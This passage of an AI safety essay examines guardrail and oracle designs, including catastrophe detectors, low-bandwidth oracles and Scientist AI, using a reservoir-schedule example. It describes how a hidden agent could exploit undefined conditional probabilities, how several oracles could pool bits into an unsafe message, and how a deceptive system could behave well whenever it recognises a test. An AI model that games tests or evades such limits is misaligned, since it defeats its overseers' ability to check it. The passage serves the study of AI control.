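For the company in the experiment, the equivalent solution is a profit of 10.5. For the repair crew, both 0% and 80% are solutions. The software has to choose between such solutions by a rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm, which here would be 80%. The flood warning has no solution, so the software would look for the forecast with the smallest error, which is just over 10% with the numbers above. That forecast would still make the operators lower the lake, but it badly understates the flood risk if they didn't. A separate forecast of the risk if nobody acts would be more useful to them.

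This design therefore answers the objection that a predictor has to ignore its own effects, as long as the predictor can evaluate the hypothetical cases accurately. The system still chooses between possible futures, but it does so in software that people can read instead of in the network's weights, which is an improvement.

Hypothetical questions cause another problem when their premise is nearly impossible. A conditional probability is a ratio that is undefined when the premise has probability zero, so training cannot determine the answer. A hidden agent inside the predictor could exploit that freedom. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends rejecting questions whose premise has a very small probability. But this rule might reject questions that a judge of tail risk should answer, because disasters often begin with improbable combinations of events. An example is "What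 happens if a record storm comes while the gate is stuck and the road is closed?"

A catastrophe detector has an easier task than an oracle whose public warnings can change the outcome they predict. The detector predicts what would happen if the company adopted the schedule, and that condition stays the same even if the label leads the company to reject the schedule. If developers use the labels only to estimate tail risk, nobody acts on any single label.

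#### Limiting how much an answer can convey

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. An oracle that can only say "yes" or "no" can hardly persuade anyone to release it. A catastrophe detector's label is an answer of this kind. The reward has to cover only one answer at a time, or the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

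Several oracles can cause the same problem. If people are sure that messages are safe only up to 5 bits, two oracles that each supply 5 bits of an answer may together produce an unsafe answer. A guardrail that labels 1,000 schedules reveals up to 1,000 bits. An estimate of tail risk is safer in this respect because developers need only the total number of catastrophic labels, which conveys at most about 20 bits even for a million outputs.

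A short answer can still do a lot of damage if people rely on it. One wrong "not catastrophic" is enough to get the reservoir schedule approved. The restriction protects against persuasion, but the repair crew example shows that a forecast can be harmful without being unusually persuasive.

### Whether building the judge presupposes safe AI

Many harms from AI outputs depend on human decisions, so predicting them requires a model of people. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a highly accurate and interpretable model of people might require general intelligence. If so, using such a model as a judge seems circular. Developers want a judge because they can't yet make powerful AI safe, but the judge would have to be a powerful AI that is already safe.

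Specifying harm raises a similar difficulty. Bengio and colleagues say that defining the harmful event well enough to withstand optimization would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They argue that their definition can be imperfect because only the guardrail uses it, and training never rewards the predictor for avoiding harm. This helps with the predictor, but an agent whose plans the guardrail checks would still search for plans that pass, including harmful ones that the definition leaves out.

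LawZero answers the circularity objection by arguing that a capable predictor might be easier to make safe than a capable agent. A system trained only to explain past data needs no human values, whereas a safe agent has to pursue the right goals in every situation. If the theorem's assumptions hold, developers could build a generally intelligent predictor without first solving the harder problem of making an agent safe. The objection therefore fails if C_bad and R_shell are small, but nobody currently knows whether they are.

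The circularity is also a practical problem. Bengio tells Wiblin that companies should not use untrusted AI systems to design the next generation, because a deceptive system may behave well whenever it recognises a test. The same warning applies to using such systems to write, train or test the judge. Wiblin expects companies to automate their AI research and then feel reassured when the AI, monitoring itself, raises no alarm.

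#### When a weaker model is enough

A judge doesn't always have to predict people accurately. In the reservoir's fault tree, a large storm, a late warning and a stuck gate coincide in 1 autumn in 10,000. If the model assumes that the repair crew never arrives, the dam's risk is also 1 in 10,000. This exceeds the limit of 1 in 100,000, so the judge rejects the schedule. If moving the inspection back to September reduces the chance of a stuck gate from 5% to 0.4%, the risk falls to 8 in 1,000,000, and the judge can approve the schedule without predicting what the crew would do.

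The cautious model has a simpler task, but it rejects some good schedules. It would reject the November inspection even if the crew were so reliable that the true risk was 1 in 1,000,000. Engineers would also need a physical safeguard, such as a lock, to keep operators from closing a working gate by mistake.

This works because the dam's physical safety margins don't depend on anyone's choices. Advice that does harm by changing what people believe has no such margin. Assuming the worst about everyone who might hear a chatbot's answer would mean blocking almost everything. A useful judge of such advice probably does need a good model of human society, and the circularity objection is strongest there.

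Developers can also begin with judges they trust only a little. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests adapting existing language models as guardrails in the short term and replacing them later with a predictor trained from scratch. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI as part of a larger system that includes independent verification and operational controls. In such a system, an early judge could be useful without being fully reliable, because its approval alone would not put a schedule into use.

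A weak judge may fall behind the systems it checks. A weak model can set safe limits for a reservoir's water and gates however clever the assistant is, because a clever plan can't change how much water a spillway carries. But the model can't guard against a plan that misleads people in ways it doesn't represent. Developers who rely on a weaker judge therefore also have to limit what the stronger system may do. For example, they could let the reservoir assistant propose lake levels and inspection dates but never write to the crew.
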